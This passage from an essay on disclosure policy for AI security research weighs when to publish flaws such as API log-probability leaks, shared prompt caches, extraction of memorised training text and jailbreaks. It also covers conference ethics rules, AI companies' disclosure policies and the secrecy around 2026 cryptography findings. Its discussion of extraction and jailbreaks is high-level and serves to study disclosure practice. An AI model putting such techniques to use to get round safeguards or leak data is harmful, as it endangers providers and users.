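The framework counts only effects on security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a publication that fails this test may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as holding AI companies to account. This applies to much of auditing. A study showing that a reseller swaps models may not make anyone more secure, but customers learn what they are paying for.

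### Why they expected AI to differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that attacks using AI often exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which society can't easily give up.

Detecting AI-made material may not help much either, because attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. Grover was a model that wrote fake news articles, and when its developers filtered out those its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The defenders are also often large technology companies whose many AI researchers might have discovered the problem without the paper.

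They tentatively concluded that publishing would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples rather than counting cases, so they did not estimate how large the fraction is.

### Flaws in an API and flaws in a model's memory

Leaks from AI services mostly don't depend on imitating people, so the main reason for expecting AI to be different does not apply to them. The general conditions still do:

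| Flaw | Could attackers find it alone? | Who can fix it? | How far does the fix reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities that expose the last layer | Probably, since a second research group did | The provider | Everyone who uses the API |
| A prompt cache shared between customers | Yes, for a few dollars | The provider | Direct customers, but not always those behind a gateway |
| Revealing sizes of encrypted messages | Probably | Each provider separately | Users of the providers that act |
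| Text memorised by a closed model | Yes, several people stumbled on it | The provider, by blocking known tricks | Everyone, but only against those tricks |
| Text memorised by a downloadable model | Yes | Nobody, in copies already downloaded | New versions only |

The first two flaws resemble software bugs but are easier to fix in one respect, because the provider changes its own servers and customers have nothing to install. A provider can do this after a private warning, so the case for publishing is that it can alert companies the researchers never tested and put pressure on those that ignored the warning. Several companies ignored Microsoft's report on message sizes.

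A paper may also be the only public record of the flaw. Software companies usually give a flaw a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenAI generally does this for software it distributes but not for problems on its own servers, so someone who later wonders why its API lost a feature will find no CVE entry explaining the change.

Fixing an API can also burden honest users more than installing a patch would, as auditors found when OpenAI restricted log-probabilities. A researcher deciding whether to report such a leak may know that the likely response will end her own line of work. The framework counts this loss only if the lost measurement was protecting someone.

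Memorised text is closer to the master-key case, because a provider can only make it harder to extract. Under the framework, this weakens the argument for publishing the exact technique. The argument for publishing the finding is still strong. Developers can act on it before they train their next model, for instance by removing duplicate passages from the training data, and authors and regulators can use it without knowing the prompts.

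Blocking known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, has some value. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They think the bigger problem is that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

### Options between full release and silence

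Researchers can leave out the most dangerous part of a result. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between publishing an idea, detailed results, code, data, a trained model and an easy-to-use tool, each of which helps different people. Unskilled attackers gain most from the code, so withholding it stops many of them. It stops few experts, who gain most from the idea and could write the code themselves. Withholding code also makes the work harder for other researchers to check.

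Withholding a single number harms a paper less than withholding its method. Carlini's team left out the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, but readers could still follow the method and check it on open models. They had to rely on OpenAI's confirmation that the width was correct.

Researchers can also commit to a secret result now and reveal it later, by publishing a hash of it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string and a changed file gives a different one, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string. Anthropic does this for software flaws that its Claude models find. It lists a hash of each finding, sometimes before it has told the software's maintainers, and publishes the details when the disclosure period ends. Readers can then hash the details to confirm that nobody has altered them. The date beside each hash comes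 from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so it isn't independent proof of when the company knew.

Hashing a bare number would not keep it secret. If a team published the hash of a model's width, anyone could hash every whole number up to 100,000 in about a second and look for the match. The team would have to attach a long random code to the number before hashing it, and reveal both later.

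Delaying publication is the most common compromise, but it protects people only if someone uses the time to build a defence. It worked for the API leaks but not fully for the memorised books.

Sharing a result only with selected firms lets them prepare before everyone else. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in software. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, the partners first asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later relaxed so that important findings could spread more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners must still allow reasonable time for patches and limit details that attackers could use. If the flaw were a leak in an AI service, telling only selected firms would leave out the small gateways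 that most need the warning.

Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those first. For example, customers behind a gateway can protect themselves from a shared cache by using their own credentials, without knowing how to time a reply. But a defence can reveal the attack, since users may work out what changed, as one did after OpenAI restricted logit bias. Publishing a detector carries a similar risk, which is why some developers keep their tests for copied models secret.

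### What conferences require of authors

Security researchers usually publish at conferences, whose reviewers can reject a paper for how its authors handled a flaw. The strictest rule on timing is in USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for that August's USENIX Security conference. Authors had to report vulnerabilities as soon as they found them or give convincing reasons why a delay was better for the public. Under this rule, Nasr's team would have had to justify waiting seven weeks to report ChatGPT's leak of memorised text, which they found in 2023.

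The guidelines cover tests on APIs that give access to private models. Before running one, researchers should consider the burden on the provider, including computing power and staff time, and the effect on its other customers, and look for ways to make the experiment smaller. Breaking a provider's terms of service does not automatically disqualify the work, but the researchers must have weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate. Under the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it.

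USENIX required all authors to include an appendix on ethics in 2026. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, only strongly encourages one. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper, and the organisers refer authors to the 2026 guidelines. Authors must still include an appendix on "open science", in which they say where others can find the code and data or explain why they can't share them.

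USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release code publicly. It still asks authors to show the code to reviewers if they can, and the reviewers must keep it confidential. This is sensible for extraction research because independent reviewers can check the work without giving attackers a tool, but it doesn't help a second team that wants to repeat the measurement on a new model a year later.

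For its 2027 meeting, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy lets authors wait longer before telling the affected companies. They must do so by the deadline for replying to reviewers, although the symposium strongly recommends doing it before they submit the paper. Authors must also complete an ethics statement and discuss how others could misuse any new form of attack. Reviewers can refer a troubling paper to a research ethics committee, which may recommend rejection. Another conference, Financial Cryptography and Data Security, adapts the same rules in its *Ethics and Etiquette*.

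These rules assume that the flaw endangers users until the company repairs it. They suit a problem like a shared cache better than a case where a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because that provider could hide the evidence if warned. The exceptions for well-argued cases probably allow a study of such a provider, but the researchers would have to persuade the reviewers.

Machine-learning researchers more often publish at conferences such as NeurIPS. Its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a second round of review, mainly for papers that raise concerns in the first. In this round, reviewers suggest ways to reduce the harm. The organisers say the process is not meant to punish authors. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, anyone who exposes a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This rule lets the company set the terms of disclosure,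 whereas USENIX and IEEE ask authors to inform the company.

### What AI companies promise and what they ask

AI companies now find flaws in other people's software, and their policies for reporting these flaws are useful to compare with the terms they offer outsiders. Anthropic's policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. These targets apply to reports made on or after January 1, 2027, and earlier reports have a limit of 90 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

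Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw on March 1, 2027. If the software's maintainers release a patch on March 20, Anthropic can announce the flaw then but would normally hold back the full technical details until April 19, so users have time to install the patch. If there is no patch, it aims to share details on March 31, or on April 14 if the maintainers are making progress and ask for more time. It may depart from this timetable for security reasons or if a repair is unusually difficult.

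OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadlines. OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes only if the software's owner agrees. It reserves the right to publish without agreement in several situations, such as when attackers are exploiting the flaw or the owner doesn't respond.

Anthropic's figures suggest a shorter deadline may be hard to meet. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Many of the reports may have been recent, so maintainers hadn't necessarily missed a deadline on the rest. Still, Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and AI relied on software being quick to patch. If AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, publishing a software flaw becomes riskier too. Anthropic says it will limit its reports to a pace maintainers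 can manage.

Anthropic sets different terms for outsiders who find a flaw in its own systems. On its HackerOne page, it supports their right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for its reply, although a volunteer who maintains free software would get 30 days and Anthropic can change its own servers without waiting for anyone to install a patch. OpenAI offers to agree on a publication date once it has a solution or a sufficient mitigation, but it may never have either for memorised text.

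An author who strictly followed the NeurIPS code could need the company's consent to publish an unwelcome finding. A deadline like the ones Anthropic sets for others would remove that veto and still give the company time to act.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to publish about their own dangerous results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing to exploit.

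Outsiders could also check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK was easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to verify because it only made an attack faster. A computer-checked proof can help with such claims, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the claim.

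The companies handled their next findings very differently. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on December 5, said that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and would not publish the methods or the exact dates of discovery.

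The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to those methods. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

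There is a good case for this secrecy under Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. A defence exists, and engineers can install it without knowing how the attack works, so publishing the method would add little protection. But the defence will spread slowly, because organisations everywhere have to replace their systems. Almost everyone who uses the internet is affected, so the companies could not warn them all in private.

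Secrecy still had a drawback, because people learned that weaknesses existed without learning how serious they were. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) cites an Axios report that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes unfounded rumours, including that encryption had been "cracked". Nobody outside the companies and the government could test the reassurances as outsiders had tested the HAWK attack.

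The two companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Academic cryptographers test a system by trying to break it, so the safeguards may block their requests too. Without special access, these researchers will find it harder to use the best models to look for the same weaknesses.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

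In her 2026 article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued for restraint in publishing but not in research. She welcomed coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, especially when engineers need time to prepare a defence. But people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also doubted that a few laboratories or one country could keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

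The joint statement cites her argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two days later, however, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that Reuters had confirmed a pause in this research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He quoted an Axios report that the Trump administration had asked for the pause and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

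Theft is a problem for Goldwasser's position because someone can steal results that a company never meant to publish. A pause reduces that risk, but it protects the public only if nobody else finds the same weaknesses in the meantime. That is unlikely to stay true for long, since two companies had already found weaknesses separately within a few months. A short pause could be worthwhile if the companies used it to secure what they had already found. During a long one, defenders would have to learn of the next weakness from whoever kept looking.
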